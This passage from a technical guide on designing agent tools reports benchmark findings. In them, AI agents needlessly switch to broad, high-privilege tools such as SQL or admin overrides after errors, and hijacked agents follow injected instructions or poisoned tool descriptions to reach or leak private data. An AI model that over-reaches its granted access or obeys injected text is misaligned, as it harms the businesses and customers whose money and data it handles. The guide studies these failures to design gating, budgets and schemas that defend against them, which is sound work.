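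| Model | No signal | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 / 6.4 | 40.6 / 5.0 | 29.8 / 11.0 | 16.2 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 / 11.8 | 48.0 / 14.0 | 21.3 / 24.4 | 6.8 / 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 / 69.1 | 3.9 / 41.4 | 7.9 / 63.4 | 2.0 / 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
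| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

The first figures alone suggest that the labels worked. They lowered over-reach on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost none to begin with. The response times didn't lower it, and with DeepSeek they raised it from 18.6% to 30.7%, so the improvement came from the content of the labels.

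The second figures are less encouraging because, with labels alone, most of the agents still used the broad tool, only later. Parkinson and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without a signal, the agent tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools, got an error from each and then switched to the same broad one. ToolPrivBench doesn't count the second run as over-reach, although retrying any of the standard tools would have worked. With both the labels and the instruction, the agent retried the first tool and finished the task.

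Adding labels to a plain instruction helps on models that over-reach often. It raised the share of tasks completed without using a broad tool from 39.5% to 51.1% on Qwen3.5-397B, and by more than ten points on DeepSeek and Kimi. But it lowered the share by about three points on GPT-5.2 and ten on Claude, so a developer would have to test the combination on the model in use.

Llama's apparent restraint is partly a failure to finish tasks. After an error it often called a tool that didn't exist, and the labels made this more common. Claude usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts that as an incomplete task, but many organizations would prefer it to an administrator override.

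Even with both signals, Qwen3.5-397B used a broad tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios, DeepSeek in 51.3% and Kimi in 57.0%, compared with only 2.4% for GPT-5.2. These numbers come from one run per condition, with scripted errors and one order of tools, and real labels would separate broad tools from narrow ones less cleanly. Parkinson and colleagues also replaced 30% of the costs with random values for two small models, and most of the benefit remained. This suggests that imperfect labels can still help, but also that a model may follow a false one, so the labels have to come from someone the host trusts.

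### Showing a risky tool only when the task needs it

Labels leave the decision with the model. Risk-aware causal gating, the method that *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes, takes part of it away by changing which tools the model can see at each step. (Permission rules outside the model act later, on calls that it has already made.)

Every tool needs a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any facts that authorize its use. The host keeps a list of facts established so far and a goal. Before each step, it does the following:

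1. It searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal.
2. It selects the tools in that sequence that could run now.
3. It hides any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorizing facts are missing.
4. If no tool is left, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing authorization. If none exists, it asks for human help.

In the broken lamp example, the goal is `refund_issued`, and `refund_order` might require the fact `refund_approved`. The tool would then stay hidden from the agent until a trusted step, such as a staff member's confirmation, records the approval.

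The search scores a sequence π of tools as

*score*(π) = Σ *c*(*t*) + λ Σ *risk*(*t*)

where *c* is a tool's base cost, usually 1, and *risk* is 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium and high risk. The operator sets λ, which is 2 by default. To look up a delivery date, `view_order` scores 1 and `run_sql` scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the host shows only `view_order`.

The formula does worse on refunds. Moving money is high-risk by the method's criteria, so `refund_order` and `run_sql` both get a 4. A sequence that views the order, confirms the approval and issues the refund scores 3 + 8 = 11, while `run_sql` alone scores 9, so the search would select the broad tool unless the developer raised its base cost. It is also hard to write a contract for a tool like `run_sql`, because the facts it can produce depend on the query. The method suits a set of purpose-built tools much better than a mixture of narrow and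 generic ones.

The evidence for gating is synthetic. The researchers who designed the method also created the 182 tasks, 100 simulated tools, contracts and attacks used to test it. Their main agent is a simple program that follows any injected instruction if the necessary tool is visible. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible. When the agent was shown only the tools on the shortest path to the goal, chosen without regard to risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With gating, none did. Seven hosted language models had the same 25% rate with shortest-path selection and 0% with gating.

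The zero follows from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the host withholds. So does the 25%, because 20 of the 80 tasks used for the attacks contained a dangerous shortcut. When the researchers let injected text forge an authorization, the gated agent also failed 25% of the time. Some authorizations are lenient even without forgery. In this benchmark, reading an email establishes approval to delete it.

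With the risk penalty λ set to 2, the gate blocked no tasks by mistake, but at λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed. The smaller penalty caused more blocking because the search chose a one-step shortcut through a risky tool. The gate then hid that tool for lack of authorization, and the agent had no other way to finish the task. A developer could easily misdiagnose this failure and lower the penalty further.

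### Making privilege a cost

Gating controls access tool by tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) instead proposes *elastic least privilege*, which gives the agent a small baseline of permissions and lets it request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission is temporary and draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use before choosing. If the budget runs out, the system revokes everything above the baseline.

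Let each extra permission *g* have a power *w* of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price per minute is then

*price* = *s* × Σ *h*(*g*) *w*(*g*)

The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, which in the main example is untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out. *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third, even if the agent has given back one of the others, because private data may still be in its context.

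In the worked example, a coding agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input. Reading the project's code then costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access opens a way to send data out, so the two permissions together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. The agent starts with read access, adds write access only after finding the bug, and returns both permissions after pushing the fix. It spends 93 units and has write access for 6 minutes. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units.

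These figures come from a short simulation, which the researchers say is not an empirical result. They chose parameters that would make the mechanism visible, and they scripted the agent to economise. The proposal's central open question is whether real models respond to prices. The label experiment answers it only partly, because its prices were fixed and nothing enforced them. Displaying prices in that experiment mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools.

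The proposal's guarantees hold even if the model ignores every price, as long as the agent can't access credentials outside the system. In the simulated attack, a hijacked agent gained read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out. It couldn't publish their contents because the ceiling on forbidden combinations blocked the request. The budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but an agent with the wrong permission can leak a secret in seconds.

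### Should the broad tool be withheld?

Offering an agent a narrow tool isn't enough to keep it from using a broader one unnecessarily. Some models reliably choose the narrow tool, and an instruction helps most of the others, but unnecessary use is still far too common for a tool that can empty the shop's account. Where the narrow tools cover the job and a mistake would be serious, the developer should also withhold the broad tool, or at least block its credential from accessing the same resources.

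ToolPrivBench can't measure what agents would lose without the broad tools, because its standard tools are always sufficient. The label experiment also never removed the broad tools. Since every standard tool works on a second call, removing the alternatives might make more agents retry and finish, or it might make them give up. In real tasks, the standard tools won't always be enough. Tu and Tu point out that tools often complement each other, and that an agent may legitimately need to write, run code or contact an outside service. They also cite AuthBench, a test in which frontier models had to specify the permissions for a task. The models both left out access the task needed and granted access it didn't, so automating the decision about what to withhold risks giving agents too little access or too much.

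Elastic least privilege has a similar problem with legitimate work that resembles an attack. Once a session has combined untrusted input with private data, the agent needs an exception from the owner to port private code to a public project. An attacker could also block the agent's ordinary tasks by wasting its budget.

Without `run_sql`, the shop's support agent can't answer unusual questions about stock, but it can pass them to a person. The loss is manageable as long as somebody is available to answer them. A coding agent needs its shell constantly, so a sandbox remains a better option than removing the shell.

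Designers can prevent some escalations by handling the errors that trigger them. The enrollment agent escalated even when told to retry, so a clearer error message may not be enough. The handler could retry after a temporary failure before returning any error to the model. For refunds, it would need to recognize repeated requests, because a retry after a timeout might otherwise pay the customer twice.

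Elastic least privilege also includes a rule for recurring requests. If an agent has needed the same extra permission in a set share of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. The shop can do this without any budget or pricing. If staff keep getting the same stock question, they can add a `check_stock` tool and still leave out `run_sql`.

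## When does a generic tool work better than purpose-built ones?

A `check_stock` tool answers one recurring question. A different question, such as which supplier's lamps arrive broken most often, needs another tool or a person, and every added tool gives the model more options to choose from. During 2025 and 2026, several companies cut most of their agents' tools, or replaced them with a shell or a code runner, and reported that the agents improved. Most of these reports measure finished tasks, cost and speed, but few measure the damage the agents could have done.

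### The arguments on each side

Generic tools cover tasks that nobody foresaw. With `run_sql`, the shop's agent could work out each supplier's breakage rate without waiting for a developer to add a tool. It could also do this in one call, because a single query can combine the tables for orders, returns and suppliers. Purpose-built tools might need a call for every order, with the model copying each order number into the next request. The definition of `run_sql` also takes up just a sentence of context, no matter how many questions the tool can answer.

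Training may also favor generic tools. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, a 2025 post from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, argue that models are better at writing code that calls a tool than at calling the tool directly, because they learn from the code of millions of open-source projects but from only a small, contrived set of tool calls. The post gives no accuracy figures. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, writes that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds command-line programs more effective for the same jobs.

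Supporters of purpose-built tools worry that generic ones require the model to get too much right. Anthropic's tool-writing guide recommends a few tools for specific, valuable workflows and warns against tools that merely wrap API endpoints. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem* reports a talk in which Sam Partee, head of engineering at the tool vendor Arcade, makes the same case. He says a programmer knows to call `getUserId` before `getCalendarEvents` and keeps track of the result, but an agent does this unreliably. In several benchmarks, which the report doesn't name, he says sequences of six or more calls fail over half the time. An 11% chance of error per call would produce about that failure rate over six calls, since 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5. Partee would therefore put the whole sequence inside one tool.

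*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a well-configured MCP server can set permissions for each tool and user and record who did what, whereas a shell gives all-or-nothing access and leaves an unreliable history.

Partee and Cloudflare both want to stop the model from carrying data between tool calls itself. Partee has a developer write the sequence of calls in code, which someone can test once and reuse. Cloudflare has the model write new code for each task, which covers more tasks, but nobody can test that code in advance.

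### From special commands to a bare shell

In coding agents, better models can reduce the need for purpose-built tools. SWE-agent, which a university research group released in 2024, fixed software bugs using commands designed for language models, such as ones to search a directory or read part of a file. The group heavily emphasized these interfaces at the time, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. Its later mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, the bash shell. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python and scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. More capable models have made much of the earlier tooling unnecessary, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms.

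That score shows that a strong model can manage without the old commands. It doesn't prove that the commands would do worse with the same model, because the score reflects the model as well as the interface. The group now runs a "Bash Only" leaderboard on SWE-bench, which gives every model the same bare shell so that the models are easier to compare.

Switching to generic tools was less straightforward for GitHub's Copilot code review, which comments on proposed code changes. Its original tools borrowed ideas from SWE-agent and returned extra lines around each match, because earlier models made few calls and often failed to fetch the context they needed. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how the company replaced them with three simpler tools that its other agents share: `grep` to search text, `glob` to find files and `view` to read them. In offline benchmarks,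 the reviews then cost more and caught fewer problems.

In the logs, the agent browsed the whole repository as if it had to learn the project. GitHub rewrote the tool instructions to match how a reviewer works: start from the changed lines, search for something specific, then read only the relevant range. With those instructions, the average review in production cost about 20% less than before, and GitHub saw no drop in quality serious enough to stop the release. The initial failure therefore came from the instructions, and a team that had tested only the swap would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the tools. Similar instructions brought no comparable gain in Copilot's command-line agent, which handles more open-ended work.

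The three new tools are general in subject but read-only. Adding a purpose-built tool alongside them may help little. When GitHub gave its coding agent a search tool that finds code by meaning, tasks took 2% less time and quality stayed the same, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026).

### Vercel's data agent

The hosting company Vercel made a much larger cut to the tools of d0, an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data by turning them into SQL. The old version had 17 tools, including a schema search, a query planner, a syntax checker and a tool for finding how tables join. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, from December 2025, describes reducing these to a single tool, but the code in the post shows two, one that runs shell commands in a sandbox and one that runs SQL. The sandbox holds files that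 define the company's metrics and tables, and the agent searches them with ordinary commands such as `grep` before writing its query.

Vercel compared the versions on five queries. The old one answered four and the new one all five. Average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, and token use from about 102,000 to 61,000. The improvement in success comes from one query, on which the old version spent 724 seconds before failing. Without that query, the averages are about 163 and 62 seconds, so the new version was still much faster. Vercel chose the queries and sells the sandbox.

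The company says the change worked only because its data files were already well organized and documented. It expects an agent working with messy files to produce bad queries faster.

Vercel's cut also provides little evidence about authority. The old version could already run SQL, so the 16 tools that Vercel removed were helping the agent think, not limiting what it could do to the database. According to a Vercel talk announcement, d0 queries the data warehouse through a read-only schema, so the worst outcomes are a wrong answer or a disclosure. The shop would need a similar restriction to copy the design safely.

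### Controlled comparisons

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, ran the most useful experiment so far. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, they gave two models the same office tasks through different interfaces. They used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company with shared services and artificial coworkers. They also used APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. The table gives average scores in percent, with Claude Opus 4.8's score listed before GPT-5.5's.

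| Interface | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents | Tokens per task, TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built tools | 44.9 / 45.3 | 41.1 / 39.8 | 945,000 / 465,000 |
| Programs that can call only those tools | 52.9 / 45.1 | 40.1 / 37.8 | 406,000 / 242,000 |
| Purpose-built tools and bash | 67.2 / 66.3 | 47.2 / 45.5 | 569,000 / 508,000 |
| Bash alone | 69.4 / 67.1 | 48.5 / 44.6 | 264,000 / 377,000 |

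Bash alone beat the purpose-built tools by more than 20 points on TheAgentCompany and by 5 to 7 points on APEX-Agents. Adding the purpose-built tools to bash produced no detectable gain, and neither did letting the agent save its own scripts as reusable tools.

The programs in the second row could loop over calls and combine them, but they could act only through the catalog. They saved tokens but raised the score in only one of four cases, so combining calls probably wasn't the shell's main advantage. More likely, the shell let agents do things that the catalog didn't offer, or agents were more fluent in the shell.

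TheAgentCompany has no tool catalog, so Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools themselves, and a better catalog might have narrowed the gap. The scores also measure only completed work and don't penalize excessive access. Mak and colleagues recommend bash alone where the operator can isolate arbitrary code execution, and programs that call tools from a fixed catalog where security or compliance rules require one.

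*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also found a large gap on 729 tasks across three business platforms, but its size varied a lot by platform. On ServiceNow, one model completed 18.5% of tasks with purpose-built tools and 77.0% through a terminal. On ERPNext, the same model completed 62.8% and 70.0%. A generic tool's lead seems to depend heavily on how well the purpose-built tools cover the work.

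Purpose-built tools work better when the generic alternative is a web browser. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents given exactly the task-specific tools they needed scored 13.79 points higher than an agent with a text-based browser and cost 54% less. Agents that had to search for their tools still scored 5.39 points higher. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) likewise found that tools helped most models that otherwise had to operate a computer through its screen. An agent using a browser has to work through pages designed for people one step at a time, while an agent with a shell can write a program. Evidence in favour of the shell therefore doesn't apply to all generic tools.

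Claims about token use need similar care. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with the command line on one software task in several agent programs. MCP used 16 times as many input tokens as the command line in Codex but 43% fewer in Claude Code. Each figure is based on two to four completed runs, and the paper calls the comparison inconclusive.

### Why long tool lists hurt

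Hosts traditionally put every tool definition into the model's context at every step. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any request. Some setups exceeded 134,000 tokens. Including all these definitions costs money, slows the agent, and leaves less room in the context for the task.

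Models also choose the wrong tool more often when the list is long. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from 640. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites a 2025 stress test with 49 to 741 tools, where performance dropped by 7% to 85%.

But length alone doesn't explain the errors. *ToolDreamer* (2025) reports steady performance for GPT-4.1 up to 128 tools and for Qwen3 up to 50, the most that each could accept in that test. The test filled these lists with randomly chosen, irrelevant tools, which a model can easily rule out. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studies the related problem of choosing between packaged skills, and identifies similarity between the options as the main cause of errors. Partee's advice to stay below about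 20 tools is therefore a rule of thumb. The shop's agent could easily confuse `refund_order` with `credit_order`, `adjust_order` and `reverse_payment`, but will rarely confuse it with `view_order`.

Permission rules work better when viewing and refunding are separate tools, but adding tools can cause more selection errors. Splitting a tool along an obvious line, such as reading versus paying, should add few errors, while splitting refunds into five variants would probably add more.

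When Copilot's agent for the code editor VS Code had all 40 or so built-in tools, it ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary calls. GitHub cut the default list to 13 tools and put the rest into four groups that the model could open when necessary. In November 2025, GitHub reported that the shorter list raised success on coding benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made responses 400 milliseconds faster on average. These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or error margins. The shorter list kept both generic and purpose-built tools, including a terminal and tools for reading and editing files.

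### Loading tools on demand

Grouping was an early form of what developers now call *tool search*. Caldwell and U (2026), in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*, describe how it works in VS Code:

1. The host loads full definitions for a small core of tools, and only names and descriptions for the others.
2. When the model needs something else, it calls a search tool with a short description of what it wants.
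3. The host compares that description with every available tool and returns the full definitions of the best matches.
4. The model calls the tool it wants, and the definition stays available for the rest of the conversation.

The host adds the new definitions at the end of the context, because rewriting the tool list at the start would lose a discount. When a prompt begins the same way as the last one, providers can reuse their earlier computation for that part and may charge only a tenth as much for it.

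In VS Code's live experiments, tool search reduced the median user's tokens per session by about 9% with GPT-5.4, 11% with GPT-5.5 and 18% with Claude models. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) reports a reduction of over 85%, but only in tokens spent on tool definitions, which are a fraction of a session's total. Both companies reported their own figures, although VS Code's come from real use. By then, VS Code's permanently loaded core had grown to about 30 tools, which account for 88% of calls, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2026).

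A search can fail to find the right tool. In GitHub's 2025 measurements, the agent was shown the right tool 94.5% of the time when the host compared meanings, 87.5% when a language model chose the tools, and 69.0% with a fixed list. Preselection did less well in an outside test, *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026), in which a small model picked a few tools before the agent started. This cut token use by 38% to 52% for three open models, but only the weakest completed more tasks, with its completion rate rising from 36.1% to 56.3%. Rai also found that a poisoned tool description could completely control the choices of a selector built by prompting a language model.

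Deferring a tool leaves it within the agent's reach, while risk-based gating keeps it out. If a search can bring up `run_sql`, a hijacked agent can search for it.

### Code that can act only through narrow functions

A compromise is to let the model write code in a general-purpose language, but allow that code to reach the outside world only through purpose-built functions. Cloudflare calls this *Code Mode*, and Anthropic calls it *code execution with MCP* or *programmatic tool calling*.

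Suppose a member of staff asks the shop's agent to refund the lamps in 40 orders from a damaged delivery, except where the customer already has a refund. With direct calls, the model might need 40 calls to view the orders and up to 40 more to refund them, and it would read every result. In the middle course, it can write one script:

```python
refunded, skipped = 0, []
for order_id in damaged_delivery:
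    order = shop.view_order(order_id=order_id)
    if order["refunded_cents"] == 0:
        shop.refund_order(order_id=order_id,
                          amount_cents=order["lamp_price_cents"],
                          reason="damaged")
        refunded += 1
    else:
        skipped.append(order_id)
print(refunded, skipped)
```

In Varda and Pai's design, the process goes as follows:

1. The host converts each tool definition into a function, with the description as a comment, and shows these functions to the model.
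2. The model writes a script and passes it to its only tool, which runs code.
3. The host starts a fresh sandbox for the script, with no internet access and no API keys.
4. When the script calls a function such as `refund_order`, the sandbox sends the request to a supervisor program outside.
5. The supervisor adds the access token and forwards the request to the right MCP server.
6. The result returns to the script. The model receives only what the script prints.

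Cloudflare uses very light sandboxes that start in a few milliseconds, so it can discard each one after a single script.

Code execution can save many tokens when a task involves a lot of data. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. With direct calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The post reports that code execution cuts token use for such an agent from 150,000 to 2,000, or 98.7%, but this is a worked example, not a measured average. Anthropic's 2026 guide reports a reduction of about 37% for complex workflows in the company's own tests. Outside Anthropic, *E-Bench* (2026) found that access to code execution sharply reduced the number of tool calls on tasks that suited it and often improved scores.

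Keeping data out of the model's context also improves security. If a script only counts the words in a thousand customer messages, an instruction hidden in one of them never reaches the model.

Rai found a weakness in the middle course by comparing it with direct calls. The three models worked in a simulated company with 42 tools, on 119 tasks built from 21 templates. In one condition, each function came with a description of its output, such as the field names. In another, the models received only the output's type, dictionary or list. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

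| Model | Direct calls | Code, results described | Code, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

With descriptions, code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than direct calls, and all three models completed at least as many tasks, although the gain for Gemma was too small to be reliable. Without descriptions, two of the models did much worse with code than with direct calls. This is probably because a model making direct calls can look at each result before choosing the next step, whereas a model writing a script has to name a field like `refunded_cents` before it has seen any results.

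Many tool definitions describe their inputs carefully but barely describe their results. In Varda and Pai's example, the generated functions are typed as returning only an object with unknown fields, which is close to the condition that did worse in Rai's test. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and used small models with their reasoning mode off, so stronger models may need less help. But a team that adopts this approach should first document what its tools return, which takes little work.

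The middle course keeps the loops, familiar language and low context use of a generic tool, along with the named operations, checkable arguments and hidden credentials of purpose-built ones. But the agent can no longer do anything the functions don't cover, and Mak and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a big loss.

The sandbox also restricts the model only as much as its functions do. One function in Varda and Pai's example fetches any web address, even though they describe their sandbox as totally isolated from the internet. A hijacked script could use that function to send out private data by putting it in the address. Their claim that the model can't write code that leaks an API key is true of the keys that the supervisor holds, but the code could still leak a key in a document that a function returns.

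Cloudflare's later MCP server uses the same name for something broader. Carey's *Code Mode* describes two tools that cover over 2,500 API operations, one to search the documentation and one to execute code. Their definitions take about 1,000 tokens, while separate tools for the same operations would take 1.17 million by Cloudflare's count. Inside the sandbox, however, the script calls a function that accepts any method and path, much like the shop's `payments_request`, so the access token is what limits the script's authority. It carries only the permissions the user selected when connecting.

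### Where approval and logging take place

It is better to check refunds in the supervisor than to approve the script as a whole. A reviewer can't tell from the refund script above how many refunds it will issue or for how much, because that depends on the orders it reads. The supervisor receives every `refund_order` request with its actual arguments, so it can apply the same rules as for a direct call, including a limit per customer and a daily total.

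Asking a person is harder, because if each refund needs approval, the script has to wait up to 40 times and the reviewer will probably stop reading the requests. The shop could instead have the script collect the orders and amounts without issuing any refunds, then pass the list to a purpose-built tool for batch refunds. The reviewer would see one request, for example 40 refunds totalling $740, with every order listed. MCP also lets a server pause during a call and ask the user to confirm a destructive action, according to Anthropic's 2026 guide.

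Logging has to move to the same boundary. Direct calls leave every request and result in the conversation, but code leaves only a script and one printed line, so the supervisor has to keep its own record of each function call. If a script crashes after the seventeenth refund, somebody will need that record to find out which customers have been paid.

This works only if the supervisor belongs to the shop. With a server like Cloudflare's, the host sees a call to `execute` and a piece of code, while the individual API requests happen on the provider's side. A host rule based on tool names therefore can't distinguish a lookup from a deletion. Safety then depends mostly on the permissions the user chose for the token, along with whatever checks and logs the provider offers.

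Anthropic notes that running code safely also requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid. For an agent that makes two or three calls per conversation, this extra work may easily outweigh the savings.

### Which conditions favour which choice

How useful a generic tool is depends mostly on the *variety of tasks*. Anthropic's 2026 guide recommends tools grouped around what the user wants to achieve, such as one `create_issue_from_thread` tool in place of four smaller ones. For services with hundreds of distinct operations, it instead recommends a thin interface that accepts code. The shop's support agent does perhaps ten things, so purpose-built tools can cover nearly all of its work. An agent that helps the shop's managers explore sales data has tasks that can't be listed in advance, so a fixed set of purpose-built tools would serve it badly.

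A generic tool can be acceptable even when the agent makes mistakes, if those mistakes can be undone. A coding agent works on files that the developer can restore, and a read-only query changes nothing. Refunds and record deletions are harder to undo. When a job includes both kinds of action, the agent can use code for the reversible part and a separate purpose-built tool for the rest.

*Untrusted input* is a strong reason to be cautious about generic tools. Vercel's d0 takes questions from employees, whereas anybody can write to the shop's support agent. Carey notes that a shell has a much broader attack surface than Cloudflare's sandbox. A generic tool can still be reasonable with untrusted input if its sandbox holds no secrets and can't send data out, but a support agent needs customer records and has to reply to customers.

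A stronger model reduces the need for some purpose-built tools much more than others. Vercel's syntax checker and GitHub's padded search results made up for weaknesses in earlier models, and both companies were right to remove them. Teams can retest such tools with every new model and drop the ones that no longer help. The $150 limit on refunds, by contrast, caps the shop's loss whichever model it uses, so a better benchmark score is no reason to remove it.

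## How should the limits of a narrow tool be drawn?

Whichever model the shop uses, somebody has to decide what its refund tool accepts, refuses and returns. Many tools begin as copies of an API, with one tool for each *endpoint*, an address that accepts one kind of request. Suppose the payment provider has a single endpoint for all actions on a payment, and a code generator turns it into this tool:

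```json
{
  "name": "post_payment_actions",
  "description": "Calls POST /v3/payment-actions.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "action": { "type": "string", "description": "e.g. 'refund'" },
      "payment_id": { "type": "string" },
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Defaults to the full payment" },
      "destination": { "type": "string", "description": "Defaults to the original card" },
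      "reason": { "type": "string", "description": "e.g. 'damaged'" }
    },
    "required": ["action", "payment_id"]
  }
}
```

The tool is narrower than `payments_request`, but the model still chooses the operation, the customer and the account that receives the money. Seven changes make it suitable for the support agent.

### Start from the task

To follow Anthropic's advice and build tools around workflows, the shop can begin by listing the requests its agent receives: a lamp broke, a parcel never arrived, a customer sent something back, a customer wants to know where a refund is. In all of them the customer knows an order number, not a payment number, and shop policy sends the money back to the original payment method. The handler can look up the payment itself, so `payment_id` and `destination` can go:

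```json
{
  "name": "order_refunds",
  "description": "Refund an order, or check its past refunds.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "action": { "type": "string", "description": "e.g. 'refund' or 'status'" },
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. A-20417" },
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000,
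                        "description": "Defaults to the full amount paid" },
      "reason": { "type": "string", "description": "e.g. 'damaged'" }
    },
    "required": ["action", "order_id"]
  }
}
```

Some models fill in every argument a tool exposes. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) connected twelve models to live commercial search APIs. When a tool exposed all twenty of its parameters, two models filled in a value they had no access to, such as a page cursor, in every call, while five never did.

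### Separate reading from writing

The `action` argument creates the same problem for permission rules as `manage_order` did, so the shop splits the tool into `view_order`, which changes nothing, and `refund_order`:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. A-20417" },
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
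      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000,
                        "description": "Defaults to the full amount paid" },
      "reason": { "type": "string", "description": "e.g. 'damaged'" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

### Replace free text

The description of `reason` gives one example and leaves the model to guess the other accepted values. In SilentProbe, Li and colleagues tested a people-search API that described its department filter the same way, with "executive" as the only example out of at least eighteen accepted terms. All 88 scored calls used a term that the server didn't recognize. The server returned an empty list with a success code, as it would for a valid search with no matches. After they put the accepted terms in an `enum`, none of 89 calls failed this way.

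Li and colleagues also sent deliberately malformed values to 27 vendors. When the schema contained a checkable rule, the caller got an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 malformed values produced a normal-looking but wrong response. Li and colleagues work for or with the company whose gateway they used, and the gateway's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors. All the calls were searches, so the study doesn't show how payment APIs behave.

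An `enum` influences the model's choice and lets a validator catch the remaining mistakes (3 of 395 calls still used a value outside the list). Some systems enforce the list during generation by blocking any token that would lead to a value outside it. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) applied this to tool names and raised one 7-billion-parameter model's correct selection rate from 49.5% to 78.1%.

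A closed list can also lead the model to choose a wrong value. One car-search API described condition as "used or new". When the task called for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" all 23 times and got plausible results for the wrong cars. A model helping a shop customer who received the wrong item has a similar problem, because "damaged", "not_delivered" and "returned" don't fit. The value "other" gives the model an accurate choice, and staff can read those cases to see which reason is missing.

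The developer should remove the `customer_id` parameter, because the handler takes the customer's identity from the logged-in session, where injected text can't change it. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide recommends that if the application already knows which order to refund, the developer should also leave out the order number, offering `submit_refund()` with no parameters and passing the number in code. The shop can do this when a customer opens the chat from an order's page. In an ordinary chat, the customer may have several recent orders, so the model still has to pick one and the handler has to check that the customer owns it.

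```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. A-20417" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000,
                        "description": "Defaults to the full amount paid" },
      "reason": { "type": "string",
                  "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "returned", "other"] }
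    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

### Reject undeclared fields and remove risky defaults

This version can still refund too much if the model misnames a field. Suppose the model tries to refund $20 of a $140 order but writes `amount` instead of `amount_cents`. The validator accepts the unknown field, the handler ignores it, and the tool refunds the full $140 by default. Servers often ignore unknown fields. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five endpoints, four ignored it and returned normal results.

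The fourth change therefore adds one line to the schema:

```json
"additionalProperties": false
```

When a schema combines several smaller ones, `additionalProperties` may reject legitimate fields because it takes into account only the fields declared beside it. Caldeira's bank example instead uses `unevaluatedProperties`, which also takes into account the fields declared in the combined parts.

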